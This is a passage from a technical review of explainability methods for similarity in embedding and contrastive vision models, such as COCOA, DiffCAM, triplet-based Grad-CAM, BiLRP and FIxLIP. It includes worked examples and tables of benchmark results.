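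An image split into a left and a right half has four possible masks. If the similarity to the original is 1 with both halves visible, 0.9 with only the left, 0.4 with only the right and 0.2 with neither, the left half scores (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475 and the right half scores (1 + 0.4)/4 = 0.35. If the right half had no effect, the similarities would be 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, and it would still score 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the left. Because a region with no effect can still get a positive score, only the differences within such a map carry information.

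Wickstrøm and colleagues give several reasons for using cosine similarity, including that it has no settings to tune and that many self-supervised losses already use it. The second reason is weaker for a model with a projection head, because the loss controls cosine similarity at the head's output and only indirectly affects similarity between the pooled features.

Cosine similarity also limits the choice of attribution method. An image's similarity to itself is 1, the highest possible value, and every derivative is zero at a maximum. Input gradients and Grad-CAM use derivatives at the unaltered image, so they would return a blank map. Random masks and Integrated Gradients avoid this problem because they use altered versions of the image. The inner product used by Crabbé and van der Schaar avoids it on pooled features, but not on the output of a projection head, where all vectors have length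 1 and the inner product equals the cosine.

Random masking introduces sampling error. Wickstrøm and colleagues prove that an error below $t$ with probability $1-\delta$ requires at least $\ln(2/\delta)/(2t^2)$ masks. They use 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error for a pixel below 0.01 with probability 0.99. By their formula, that would take about 26,500 masks, and 3,000 guarantee only an error below 0.03 with that probability. The bound is a worst case, so the errors may be smaller, but in the example above 0.03 is a quarter of the difference between the two halves.

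They also estimate each pixel's uncertainty from how much the similarity varies across the masks that leave it visible. In a photograph of two birds, three encoders all gave the bird in front a high score with low uncertainty but disagreed about the one behind it. Removing the uncertain parts of a map made it more faithful in their tests. *REPEAT* (2024), a follow-up to this work, argues that the spread around a score doesn't show whether a pixel is certainly important, and proposes estimating how certain it is that the pixel counts as important at all. *Finding NEM-U* (Møller, Igel and colleagues, 2024) describes existing methods for explaining embeddings as tending to be either inaccurate or slow, and uses a neural network to generate the masks.

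### Choosing what to compare with

Lin and colleagues accept that one should explain a similarity, but they object to comparing an image only with itself. Self-similarity can't explain why a model places a photograph near certain dogs and far from certain cats, because neither the dogs nor the cats appear in the target. They also object that a feature can bring an altered image closer to the original from any direction in the embedding space, including from regions that correspond to no sensible picture. The feature may then score high merely because it distinguishes the photograph from noise.

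Their own method, COCOA (short for "contrastive corpus attribution"), needs two sets of examples: a corpus $C$, which the user wants to compare the image with, and a foil $F$ to contrast it against. The target is the mean similarity to the corpus minus the mean similarity to the foil:

$$\hat\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x^c \in C} s_f(x, x^c) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x^v \in F} s_f(x, x^v),$$

with $s_f$ the cosine similarity of two embeddings. This is a single differentiable number, so any of the usual attribution methods can explain it. With one corpus image and no foil the target becomes the similarity of two individual inputs, although only one of them varies.

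In an invented example, two dogs have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and two cats have (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The photograph to explain has the embedding (0.96, 0.28). A developer covers the animal's muzzle first and then its ears.

| Photograph | Embedding | Similarity to itself | Mean similarity to dogs | Mean similarity to cats | Dogs minus cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (0.96, 0.28) | 1 | 0.948 | 0.540 | 0.408 |
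| Muzzle covered | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.780 | 0.900 | −0.120 |
| Ears covered | (0.936, −0.352) | 0.8 | 0.737 | −0.036 | 0.773 |

Covering either the muzzle or the ears lowers self-similarity by 0.2, so the two matter equally by that measure. In the last column, covering the muzzle lowers the target by 0.528 while covering the ears raises it by 0.365, so the muzzle counted towards dog and the ears towards cat. A positive score means "more like the corpus than like the foil", which does not necessarily mean "more like the corpus". With the ears covered, the photograph became less similar to the dogs as well, and the difference rose only because the photograph lost even more similarity to the cats.

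The calculation has a geometric interpretation. The mean of the dogs is (0.9, 0.3) and the mean of the cats is (0.3, 0.9), so the direction from cats to dogs is (0.6, −0.6). The inner product of the unaltered photograph with this direction is 0.6 × 0.96 − 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.408, the same value as in the table. Lin and colleagues prove that the two values always match for embeddings scaled to length 1 before averaging. A feature scores high if it turns the image's embedding towards the corpus mean and away from the foil mean. The direction serves the same purpose as a probe's weights for a class, and under some conditions the two coincide, but the direction comes from averaging examples instead of from training.

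Averaging can mislead users when the corpus is mixed. Lin and colleagues show that the target for a corpus with several groups is the average of the groups' targets, weighted by group size. In the explanation for a corpus of 90 spaniels and 10 greyhounds, spaniels get 90% of the weight, and users can't tell this from the heatmap.

### How COCOA performed

Lin and colleagues tested the target on three networks: a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with SimCLR; a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10 with SimSiam, a self-supervised method that pulls altered copies of an image together without pushing other images away; and an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier that separates normal from abnormal X-rays of bones and joints with 80.54% accuracy. They explained 250 images for each of the first two networks and 50 X-rays for the third. The corpus contained 100 training images of one class, and the foil contained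 1,500 random training images.

The foil was random, so it also contained images of the corpus class. With two classes this matters little, because if a share $p$ of the foil comes from the corpus class, the expected direction shrinks by a factor of $1-p$ but still points the same way. The foil size of 1,500 comes from an error bound for networks with non-negative features, which requires about 1,060 images to keep the error below 0.05 with probability 0.99. For a projection head, whose outputs can be negative, the corresponding number is about 4,240. In practice, Lin and colleagues found little difference between foils of 100 and 5,000 images. A corpus of one image could work well, and results hardly changed beyond 20.

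They compared four targets, which arise from using the image itself or the corpus, each with and without a foil. They scored each map by insertion and deletion in two ways. The first plotted the corpus-and-foil target itself, and COCOA won everywhere, which Lin and colleagues call "perhaps unsurprising", since the maps explain that very number. The more telling test plotted the class probability from a linear classifier on the embedding, or from the network's own last layer for the X-rays, using the class that the classifier assigned to most of the corpus. COCOA does not use this classifier. These are the results with RISE when the image belonged to the class of the corpus:

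| Target explained | SimCLR, insertion | SimCLR, deletion | SimSiam, insertion | SimSiam, deletion | X-rays, insertion | X-rays, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.396 | 0.160 | 0.630 | 0.283 | 0.704 | 0.600 |
| Itself minus foil | 0.424 | 0.141 | 0.632 | 0.279 | 0.730 | 0.534 |
| Corpus | 0.394 | 0.166 | 0.588 | 0.314 | 0.701 | 0.617 |
| Corpus minus foil (COCOA) | 0.456 | 0.126 | 0.663 | 0.256 | 0.840 | 0.415 |
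| Random map | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.624 | 0.629 |

Higher insertion and lower deletion scores are better, and COCOA has the best value in every column. Comparing the image with a corpus instead of with itself does not improve the maps on its own, and on SimSiam it makes them worse. The maps improve when the corpus is combined with a foil. In the deletion test on the X-rays, self-similarity maps scored 0.600, barely better than random maps at 0.629, while COCOA's maps scored 0.415.

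COCOA did not win every comparison. With Integrated Gradients on CIFAR10, self-similarity had the better insertion score (0.403 against 0.386), although the reported margins of error overlap slightly and COCOA had the better deletion score (0.230 against 0.249). When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with plain inner products instead of cosines, COCOA had the better insertion score (0.379 against 0.343). This reversal suggests that neither target is clearly better in this one setting.

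The targets differ most when the image does not belong to the class of the corpus, for instance when the user asks which pixels of a dog photograph make it similar to cats. The insertion scores with RISE were:

| Target explained | SimCLR | SimSiam | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.00037 | 0.039 | 0.330 |
| Corpus minus foil (COCOA) | 0.00095 | 0.107 | 0.590 |
| Random map | 0.00049 | 0.070 | 0.406 |

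Self-similarity does worse than a random map here because it inserts the most dog-like pixels first, and those lower the probability of "cat". This isn't a defect in the method, but it confirms that self-similarity cannot be used to answer a question about another class. The SimCLR column is weaker evidence because its classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, so all the probabilities are tiny, and because the margins of error for COCOA and random maps overlap in the matching deletion test.

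Lin and colleagues' experiment shows that a corpus with a foil is a better similarity target than the image alone. It does not settle whether a similarity target is better than a class score, because none of its four targets is a class score or the class probability used to judge the maps. Someone who prefers a linear probe can reply that if class probability is the standard, one might as well explain it directly.

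A corpus allows comparisons that a fixed list of classes rules out. Lin and colleagues note that the corpus can be pictures of a class that a CIFAR10 model never trained on. In a face-recognition system, it could be the stored photographs of a new employee. With CLIP, which is trained to place images and captions in one space, the corpus can be a sentence. Lin and colleagues contrasted "This is a photo of a bee" with the same sentence about a flower, and the map highlighted the bee. By comparison, the self-similarity map of a mountain landscape had high and low scores scattered over both the mountain and the clouds.

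Lin and colleagues also used COCOA to study what survives SimCLR's image alterations, with the original photograph as the only corpus example. For a photograph of an English springer, the map highlighted the dog's face in every altered copy that the classifier still labelled correctly. When the photograph was rotated by 90 degrees, the classifier switched to "llama" and the map highlighted the body. These are single pictures chosen for display, so they illustrate the kind of question a developer could pursue but are much weaker evidence than the tables. Whichever method is chosen, COCOA cannot explain similarity to a corpus about which the model has learned nothing, and they leave a test for this condition to future work.

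### Differences from a reference group

*DiffCAM* (CVPR 2025) criticizes explanations based on class scores. In its example, a model predicts whether students pass a language test from their reading and writing scores, and gives writing more weight. One student writes as well as the average student who passed but reads badly, and fails. A method that follows the classifier's weights attributes every failure to writing, but compared with the students who passed, this student is weak only in reading. Grad-CAM on a linear probe has the same fault because its channel weights for a class are identical for all images.

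The method therefore computes new weights for each image. Let $z$ be the image's pooled features, $\hat{z}^{(i)}$ the pooled features of the reference images and $\hat\mu$ their mean. DiffCAM looks for the direction $w$ along which the image lies as far as possible from the reference mean, relative to how much the reference images differ among themselves:

$$J(w) = \frac{\big(w^\top z - w^\top\hat\mu\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(w^\top \hat{z}^{(i)} - w^\top\hat\mu\big)^2}.$$

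The solution is

$$w^* = S_v^{-1}(z - \hat\mu), \qquad S_v = \sum_i (\hat{z}^{(i)} - \hat\mu)(\hat{z}^{(i)} - \hat\mu)^\top,$$

and the map is $\sum_k w^*_k A^k$, the familiar weighted sum of feature maps. To keep the inverse stable, the method adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $S_v$.

The earlier two-channel image has channel averages (3, 4). Suppose four reference images have averages (1, 1), (1, 5), (2, 3) and (0, 3). Their mean is (1, 3), so the image exceeds it by (2, 1). The reference images' squared deviations from the mean add up to 2 in the first channel and 8 in the second. Ignoring $\lambda$, the weights are 2/2 = 1 and 1/8 = 0.125. The second channel has a small weight because the reference images vary so much in it that an excess of 1 is not unusual. The four positions receive 8, 4.5, 0.5 and 1, so the map is brightest at the top left.

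COCOA has no such correction for variation within a set. DiffCAM has no corpus and contrasts the image itself with one group, so it is similar to "itself minus foil". The group determines what the map explains. For an image of a 9, a contrast with all other classes shows why it counts as a 9, a contrast with images of 0 shows why it is not a 0, and a contrast with images of its own class shows what is unusual about it. When DiffCAM contrasted handwritten zeros with their own class, it marked gaps in the loop and stray strokes. A classifier had mistaken most of these zeros for sixes.

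The inverse makes the map depend strongly on the constant $\lambda$. For ImageNet, *DiffCAM* uses the 100 class means most similar to the image as its reference group. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, but 100 points can vary in at most 99 independent directions. In the remaining directions the variation is zero, so $\lambda$ alone sets the denominator, and a small $\lambda$ gives these directions the largest weights. A reference group drawn from a single class may cause the same problem in a supervised contrastive model, because the loss penalizes variation within a class.

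The numerical results are good, but most of them do not measure faithfulness. On 500 ImageNet photographs, *DiffCAM* compared the maps with boxes that people drew around the objects, using the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better).

| Network and images | DiffCAM | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.741 | 0.727 | 0.738 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.726 | 0.792 |
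| Inception-v3, pneumonia X-rays | 0.492 | 0.467 | 0.366 |
| Inception-v3, collapsed-lung X-rays | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.071 |

LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights every position separately, performs about as well as DiffCAM on photographs but worse on X-rays. All methods do badly on the collapsed-lung images. In a test on bird species, where the map should mark the body parts that distinguish two species, DiffCAM had the highest precision of four methods, 0.83 for random pairs of species and 0.61 for similar ones.

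Agreement with a box or a body part shows that a map matches what people expect. To test faithfulness, the researchers replaced the top 25%, 50% or 75% of pixels in 1,000 images and recorded the drop in class probability. DiffCAM was no more than competitive with the other methods on this test, though it also passed a weight-randomisation test. The numerical comparisons used only classifiers. For self-supervised models, where DiffCAM's independence from class scores matters most, the only evidence is a few pictures. The paper lists as a limitation the method's assumption of a linear classifier on top of the last features. A contrastive model has a nonlinear projection head there during training.

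### Recent use and a missing test

*Understanding Perturbed Parameter Ensemble Sensitivities Using A Contrastive Learning Approach* (Fan, Gagne and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarity target to compare climate simulations with satellite observations, a task for which class labels would be irrelevant. Fan and colleagues trained a self-supervised contrastive model on monthly maps of clouds and radiation from two sets of 100 simulations. The sets differed only in how they computed rain formation. Fan and colleagues then embedded the observations in the same space and applied Integrated Gradients to the cosine distance between embeddings. The resulting maps show which regions and variables separate the simulations from the observations. Most of the difference came from cloud water and reflected sunlight, especially over low ocean clouds and the storm tracks of the middle latitudes.

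The simulations allow a check that photographs don't, because the climate modellers deliberately varied 34 physical parameters. Fan and colleagues correlated the attribution in each region with these parameters. The strongest correlations involved cloud microphysics, turbulence near the ground and deep convection, all of which plausibly affect clouds. This supports the view that the distances reflect physical differences, but it is weaker evidence that the attributions correctly divide the network's computed distance among the regions.

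Tests on models trained with the supervised contrastive or triplet loss are hard to find. Lin and colleagues used two self-supervised networks and a cross-entropy classifier. Arrighi and colleagues trained networks with both supervised losses, but none of their explanations used similarity as the target.

Results may well differ on such models. Suppose supervised contrastive training succeeded completely and gave every cow photograph the same embedding $u$ of length 1. An altered photograph's similarity to its original would then be the inner product of its embedding with $u$, and so would its similarity to any other cow photograph or to a whole corpus of them. Self-similarity would no longer be opaque, because it would measure how closely the altered photograph resembled a cow. Much of the objection by Lin and colleagues would no longer apply, though asking why the animal is not a horse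 would still require a foil.

Real training stops short of this, and the loss groups the outputs of the projection head rather than the pooled features that people keep, so those features may preserve many differences between individual cows. Testing how far the two targets agree on a trained network would require one supervised contrastive model, a corpus for each class, and maps for both targets before and after the projection head.

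## The view that pairs of inputs should be explained together

A similarity score involves two inputs, but the targets discussed so far vary only one of them. Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022) argue in *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* that reusing single-image methods unchanged gives inaccurate explanations, because those methods typically assume independent inputs, while a contrastive model learns from inputs that depend on each other. They instead want two maps, one per image, that together account for the similarity score. In face verification, for example, the system accepts or rejects a pair of photographs, and someone who asks why it rejected them has no reason to treat either photograph as fixed.

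The network embeds each image separately, and a formula then compares the two embeddings. If the second image stays fixed, the similarity is a function of the first alone, and a single-image method can still explain it correctly. The resulting map shows which parts of the first image matter to the similarity, given the second. It does not show which part of one image the model matched with which part of the other, or how the similarity behaves when both images change.

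### The triplet loss as the target

Comparisons entered Grad-CAM before this argument, in work on supervised embedding networks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks*, replace the class score with the triplet loss and proceed as follows:

1. Take a training image as the anchor and sample 50 triplets around it whose loss is above zero.
2. For each triplet, compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the anchor's feature maps and average it over the positions. This gives one weight per channel.
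3. Average the weights over the 50 triplets and keep only the 50 channels, out of 2,048, with the highest weights.
4. Store these weights with the image's embedding, and repeat this for the whole training set.
5. For a test image, find the training image with the nearest embedding, borrow its weights and apply them to the test image's own feature maps.

The last step is needed because a test image has no label, so its positives and negatives are unknown. Chen and colleagues reason that neighbours in the embedding space usually share attributes, such as a red head, and that the same channels respond to them. The map for a test image therefore shows where in that image the channels that mattered for another bird are active.

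This method is mathematically related to the corpus and foil of Lin and colleagues. When the loss is above zero, its derivative with respect to the anchor's embedding is $2(f_n - f_p)$, where $f_p$ and $f_n$ are the embeddings of the positive and the negative. Averaged over 50 triplets, this direction runs from the mean positive to the mean negative, the reverse of the direction from foil to corpus. The sign matters because Grad-CAM keeps what increases the target. Here the target is the loss, so increasing a channel with a positive weight would increase the loss and move the bird towards other species. Chen and colleagues' formula has no minus sign, so unless their software adds one, the maps highlight evidence against the correct grouping.

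They also tried the plain difference between the two distances as a target and found it significantly less accurate than the triplet loss. The two have the same derivative whenever the loss is above zero, so the loss probably does better because it leaves out triplets that the model already handles correctly.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on CUB200, which has 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species. They trained a ResNet-50 on the first 100 species and drew maps for the other 100. Each score below is the share of a map's activation that falls inside a box around the bird or inside its outline. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that computes the channel weights with second derivatives.

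| Source of the channel weights | Grad-CAM, box | Grad-CAM, outline | Grad-CAM++, box | Grad-CAM++, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One triplet, all channels | 0.615 | 0.380 | 0.772 | 0.543 |
| 50 triplets, all channels | 0.643 | 0.416 | 0.767 | 0.538 |
| 50 triplets, top 50 channels | 0.760 | 0.534 | 0.776 | 0.549 |

A uniform map would score 0.543 for the box and 0.275 for the outline. Averaging over triplets adds little with Grad-CAM, and most of the gain comes from dropping channels. The single highest-weighted channel did better than all 2,048 together (0.68 against 0.64 for the box). With Grad-CAM++, one triplet gives nearly the best result. The database can also be small. Replacing the full training set with 50 cluster centres gave 0.750 instead of 0.760.

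These scores measure whether the map lies on the bird, not whether it is faithful to the network's computation. Discarding 1,998 channels makes the map match the bird's shape more closely, but the network still uses those channels to compute the embedding. Chen and colleagues also applied the bird model to everyday scenes with several objects. In most of the examples they show, the maps highlighted the birds, but in one the map highlighted a dog.

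Bachhawat (2024), in *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks*, removes the triplets. His target is $y \cdot p$, where $y$ is the network's output before scaling to length 1 and $p$ is a proxy, a vector of length 1 that represents what the map should explain. The proxy can be the mean embedding of a class or the image's own embedding. If the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer with weights $W$, the channel weights are

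$$\alpha = \frac{1}{Z}\,W p.$$

For a classifier, a proxy with a 1 at one class and zeros elsewhere selects that class's weights, so the method becomes ordinary Grad-CAM. If the proxy is the image's own embedding, the target is Crabbé and van der Schaar's self-similarity divided by a constant. Leaving $y$ unscaled avoids the blank map that cosine self-similarity would produce.

On CUB200, with all channels, the image's own embedding scored 0.776 for the box and the class mean scored 0.789. Keeping only the top 50 channels lowered these scores to 0.757 and 0.764. The results look slightly better than those of Chen and colleagues, but small gaps between the two studies mean little because they must have processed the images differently. The uniform map's score depends only on the images and the boxes, yet it is 0.522 in one study and 0.543 in the other. Bachhawat also presents his method as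 more stable, with a standard deviation of about 0.004 against 0.152, but his figure is the variation across eight trained models and theirs is probably the variation across images.

Finding the bird therefore did not require positives or negatives. This is only weak evidence against the strong form of the claim that single-image methods are inadequate, because a map can cover the bird without showing why the network placed the image near one species and far from another.

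### Covering both images

The argument for pairs is more convincing for methods that hide parts of the image. In what Sammani and colleagues call conditional occlusion, a black square of 64 by 64 pixels slides across one image while the other stays intact, and the method records how far the similarity falls. They object that the similarity may hardly fall if the area around the square is enough to recognise the match. For example, when the square covers a dog's face, the body can still match the dog in the other photograph, and the map then gives the face a low score.

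The problem appears in a toy embedding with one coordinate for a dog's head and one for its body. Each coordinate is 1 when that part is visible and 0 when it is covered.

| Visible in photograph 1 | Visible in photograph 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Head and body | Head and body | 1 |
| Body | Head and body | 0.71 |
| Body | Head | 0 |
| Body | Body | 1 |

Covering the head in one photograph lowers the similarity only moderately. The similarity reaches zero when the two photographs no longer show the same part, which requires the method to cover something in both.

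Sammani and colleagues therefore propose pairwise occlusion, which covers a random rectangle in each image at the same time. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sample 100 masks of varying shapes, each covering 10% to 30% of the image. A softmax converts the results into scores. The method assigns each score only to the covered region in the image whose features have the smaller norm. If one mask hides a dog's face and the other hides a patch of wall, the face should receive the score.

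Two details weaken the method. The softmax must run over the drops in similarity, since otherwise masks that changed nothing would score highest. Without rescaling, this softmax is rather flat, and a drop of 0.6 scores only 1.8 times as high as no drop. The method also credits only one region, which discards the information that two particular regions were hidden together.

Interaction-CAM applies the same idea to feature maps. Let $A_1^k$ and $A_2^k$ be channel $k$ in the two images, $z_1^k$ and $z_2^k$ their averages, and $s$ the similarity. The map for the first image is

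$$E_1 = \sum_k \big[\,j^k g_1^k\,\big]_+ A_1^k, \qquad j^k = z_1^k z_2^k, \qquad g_1^k = \max_l \sum_{\text{positions}} \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_1^k}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_2^l},$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The factor $j^k$ is large only if both images activate the channel. The factor $g_1^k$ is large if the derivatives for this channel agree with those for some channel of the other image. Sammani and colleagues also tried replacing the averages in $j^k$ with maxima or with an attention mechanism.

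They justify the extra factors by saying that plain Grad-CAM, applied to the similarity, explains each image independently of the other, but each explanation in fact depends on both images. If the similarity is the inner product of the pooled features, its derivative with respect to $A_1^k$ is $z_2^k/Z$, so the weights for the first image come entirely from the second. The values of the plain map sum to $\sum_k z_1^k z_2^k$, so the map divides the similarity exactly. With a projection head, the derivative is more complicated but still depends on the other image.

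In the same simple case, with non-negative features, Interaction-CAM's weights are proportional to $z_1^k (z_2^k)^2$. If the earlier two-channel image, with averages (3, 4), is paired with an image whose averages are (4, 1), plain Grad-CAM weights the channels 4 to 1 and Interaction-CAM weights them 12 to 1. With the top-left value scaled to 1 in each map, the other three values fall from 0.63, 0.13 and 0.25 to 0.54, 0.04 and 0.08. The Interaction-CAM map concentrates more on what the two images share, but its values no longer add up to the similarity.

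### Scoring pairs of features

Even when each image's map is computed with reference to the other image, the two maps can't show which regions matched. For example, suppose the first photograph shows a dog on the left and a car on the right. The left region contributes (1, 0) to the embedding and the right region contributes (0, 1), so the embedding is their sum, (1, 1). Three possible second photographs have the same embedding. A also shows a dog on the left and a car on the right, B shows them the other way round, and in C each half contributes (0.5, 0.5). Each pair of regions, one from each photograph, contributes the inner product of their vectors to the similarity.

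| Region in first photograph, region in second | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Left, right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right, left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right, right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total similarity | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A separate map for either photograph adds up the pairs that include each region, and every region always gets 1. The maps are the same in all three cases, although the dog matched a different part of the second photograph each time.

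Second-order attribution keeps the full table. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from a linear embedding with weights $W$, for which the similarity of inputs $x$ and $x'$ splits exactly into pairs:

$$\langle Wx, Wx' \rangle = \sum_{i,i'} \langle W_{:,i}, W_{:,i'} \rangle\, x_i x'_{i'}.$$

A pair scores high if both features are present and the model responds to them jointly. For deep networks, Eberle and colleagues build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output value backwards through the network and divides it at each layer among the units that contributed to it. Their method, BiLRP, runs LRP for every coordinate $m$ of the embedding $\phi$ in both images and combines the results:

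$$\text{BiLRP}(x,x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x) \otimes \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x').$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of one map is multiplied by every entry of the other. The individual coordinates don't have to be meaningful, because the sum covers all of them. In ReLU networks without constant terms, the scores add up to the similarity. An embedding with $h$ coordinates takes $2h$ backward passes, so for a large image network Eberle and colleagues first projected the features onto 100 random directions.

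They also built a test with a known answer, which is rare in this field. They trained a neural network to reproduce, almost perfectly, the output of a simple program that counts the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. The true explanation is the list of matching digits. BiLRP came closer to it than three simpler methods, including one that multiplies second derivatives by the inputs and wrongly produced some negative scores. The test assumes that the program's explanation also applies to the network, although the network might compute the same outputs differently.

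For photographs, explaining two images together revealed matches that separate maps could have hidden. A VGG-16 classifier's features matched a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head. For faces, BiLRP showed that similarity in the last feature layer depended on little more than eyes or noses, while similarity in a middle layer depended on more of the face. Eberle and colleagues then trained classifiers on each layer, and the results confirmed the weakness that the explanation had suggested. On one collection of faces, accuracy was 0.62 with the middle layer and 0.19 with the last.

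Later work applied BiLRP to other encoders. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) adapts BiLRP's propagation rules to language models. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) applies the method to models trained without labels and sums the scores of pixel pairs over pairs of patches to keep the result readable.

A second line of work extends Integrated Gradients. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) does this for models that pass two inputs through the same encoder, and *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) turns to CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. The method averages all derivatives of an embedding along the path from a reference input $r$ to the actual input $x$, which gives a matrix $J$, and does the same for the other input. The product of the two matrices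 scores each pair:

$$\langle f(x)-f(r),\, f'(x')-f'(r')\rangle = \sum_{i,i'} (x_i - r_i)\,\big[J^\top J'\big]_{ii'}\,(x'_{i'} - r'_{i'}).$$

The left side equals the similarity only if the references have embeddings of zero; otherwise, it also includes terms involving the references. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that BiLRP also multiplies two matrices of this kind but obtains them from propagation rules instead of an integral.

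Researchers were still using these integrated Jacobians in August 2026, when *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) used CLIP to predict where people look while they listen to a sentence. Ordinary Integrated Gradients works on models with two encoders if one input is fixed, but it then can't link a word to a patch of the image. The study overstates this limitation when it describes the method as inapplicable to such models.

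Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, need no derivatives. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of image patches and words and fits a simple model to the resulting similarities. For a set $M$ of visible parts, the fitted similarity is

$$\hat\nu(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{\{i,j\}},$$

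with a constant, a score for each part and a score for each pair, including pairs within the same image or caption. A setting $p$ gives the probability that a part stays visible, so a high $p$ avoids nearly empty inputs unlike anything in the training data. Because the encoders work separately, 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions require only 2,000 encodings but yield a million similarities.

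To test whether pairs are necessary, Baniecki and colleagues joined four photographs into one image and wrote captions naming one to four of the objects. They measured the share of each explanation that linked words to the right photographs. Random scores would give 0.25. Grad-ECLIP, a single-feature method, fell from 0.68 with one object to 0.28 with four, while FIxLIP with $p = 0.7$ stayed between 0.81 and 0.85. This confirms the expected limit of single-feature methods, which give each patch only one score and so cannot assign it to a particular word.

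Scoring only the pairs between image and caption isn't enough either. XCLIP, which does this, had the best result with four objects (0.92) but ranked parts poorly in insertion and deletion. Baniecki and colleagues attribute the poor ranking to XCLIP leaving out individual effects and pairs within the same input. There are also too many pairs for a person to view them all. With 196 image patches and 30 words or word pieces there are 25,425 pairs, and two images of 196 patches each would have 38,416 pairs even without counting those within each image. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same decomposition to a medical version of CLIP.

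### Tests that alter one image or both

Two maps also need a different deletion test, and Sammani and colleagues use two versions. The simultaneous test removes the 224 highest-ranked remaining pixels from both images at each step and measures the similarity of the resulting images. The conditional test removes pixels from only one image, compares it with the other, intact image, and averages the results over both directions. The insertion test has the same two versions but starts from heavily blurred images.

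They applied these tests to 2,000 ImageNet photographs and five self-supervised models: two sizes of SimCLRv2, SimSiam, Barlow Twins and MoCov3. Barlow Twins uses no negative examples, and Sammani and colleagues do not count its training as contrastive. MoCov3 differs from the others in using a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-50, and separate encoders for the two views of an image. These are some of the results for the smaller SimCLRv2:

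| Method | Simultaneous insertion | Simultaneous deletion | Conditional insertion | Conditional deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional occlusion | 0.781 | 0.748 | 0.611 | 0.217 |
| Pairwise occlusion | 0.757 | 0.632 | 0.602 | 0.278 |
| Plain Grad-CAM | 0.781 | 0.764 | 0.623 | 0.236 |
| Interaction-CAM (maxima) | 0.795 | 0.778 | 0.627 | 0.228 |
| Input times gradient | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.558 | 0.102 |
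| Averaged Transforms, guided | 0.901 | 0.915 | 0.680 | 0.075 |

Averaged Transforms, another of their proposals, averages the input gradient over increasing strengths of an alteration such as blur. "Guided" means that it uses guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that failed the weight-randomisation test in earlier work. Sammani and colleagues judged the maps by eye and report that their version passes the test.

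The rankings reverse from test to test. Gradient methods lead on simultaneous insertion and conditional deletion, but on simultaneous deletion, where a lower area is better, their areas range from 0.84 to 0.92. Pairwise occlusion has the best area on simultaneous deletion, 0.632, but the worst on conditional deletion. Sammani and colleagues concede that conditional occlusion does better than their pairwise method on nearly all measures. They suggest this is because pairwise occlusion gives every pixel in a rectangle the same score, while the test removes pixels individually.

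This does not explain the high areas of the gradient methods. Sammani and colleagues attribute gradual curves in the simultaneous test to context that still allows a match. But the test has a simpler problem. Once every pixel has been removed, both images are blank, so the encoder gives them identical embeddings, whose cosine similarity is 1. The curve therefore runs from the original similarity to 1, however good the map is. The last row of the head-and-body table shows the same effect after partial removal. Removing the important pixels early may also make the images alike early, which gives a good map a worse score.

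If context preserved the match, a damaged image should also remain similar to the intact partner, which contains all of that context. In the published results for guided Averaged Transforms, however, the average similarity to the intact partner is 0.075, while the two damaged images have an average similarity of 0.915. Both damaged images must therefore have become very different from the originals but similar to each other. Across all 17 methods and variants listed for this model, the two deletion areas have a correlation of about −0.94, so methods that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

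The drop in similarity when only the highlighted regions remain shows the same pattern. For unguided Averaged Transforms, the drop is 0.043 if both images are reduced this way, but 0.929 if one stays intact. The reduced images resemble each other but hardly resemble the photographs they came from.

The explanation also fits the other ResNet models, but not MoCov3, where conditional occlusion has the lowest area on both deletion tests (0.622 and 0.280). Separate encoders can give two blank images different embeddings, so the similarity need not return to exactly 1, though the change of architecture could also matter. The published areas don't prove that blankness causes all of the reversal, since scattered holes might give two images similar embeddings long before the images are empty. Plotting the similarity curves would help, because they should fall and then rise towards 1.

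The flaw affects Sammani and colleagues' advice. They average the simultaneous and conditional areas, and conditional occlusion then scores best on deletion across the five models. On conditional deletion alone, gradient methods score best on four of the five. This doesn't establish that gradient maps are more faithful, because removing scattered pixels may damage an image more than removing a solid patch, and the tables include no random map for comparison.

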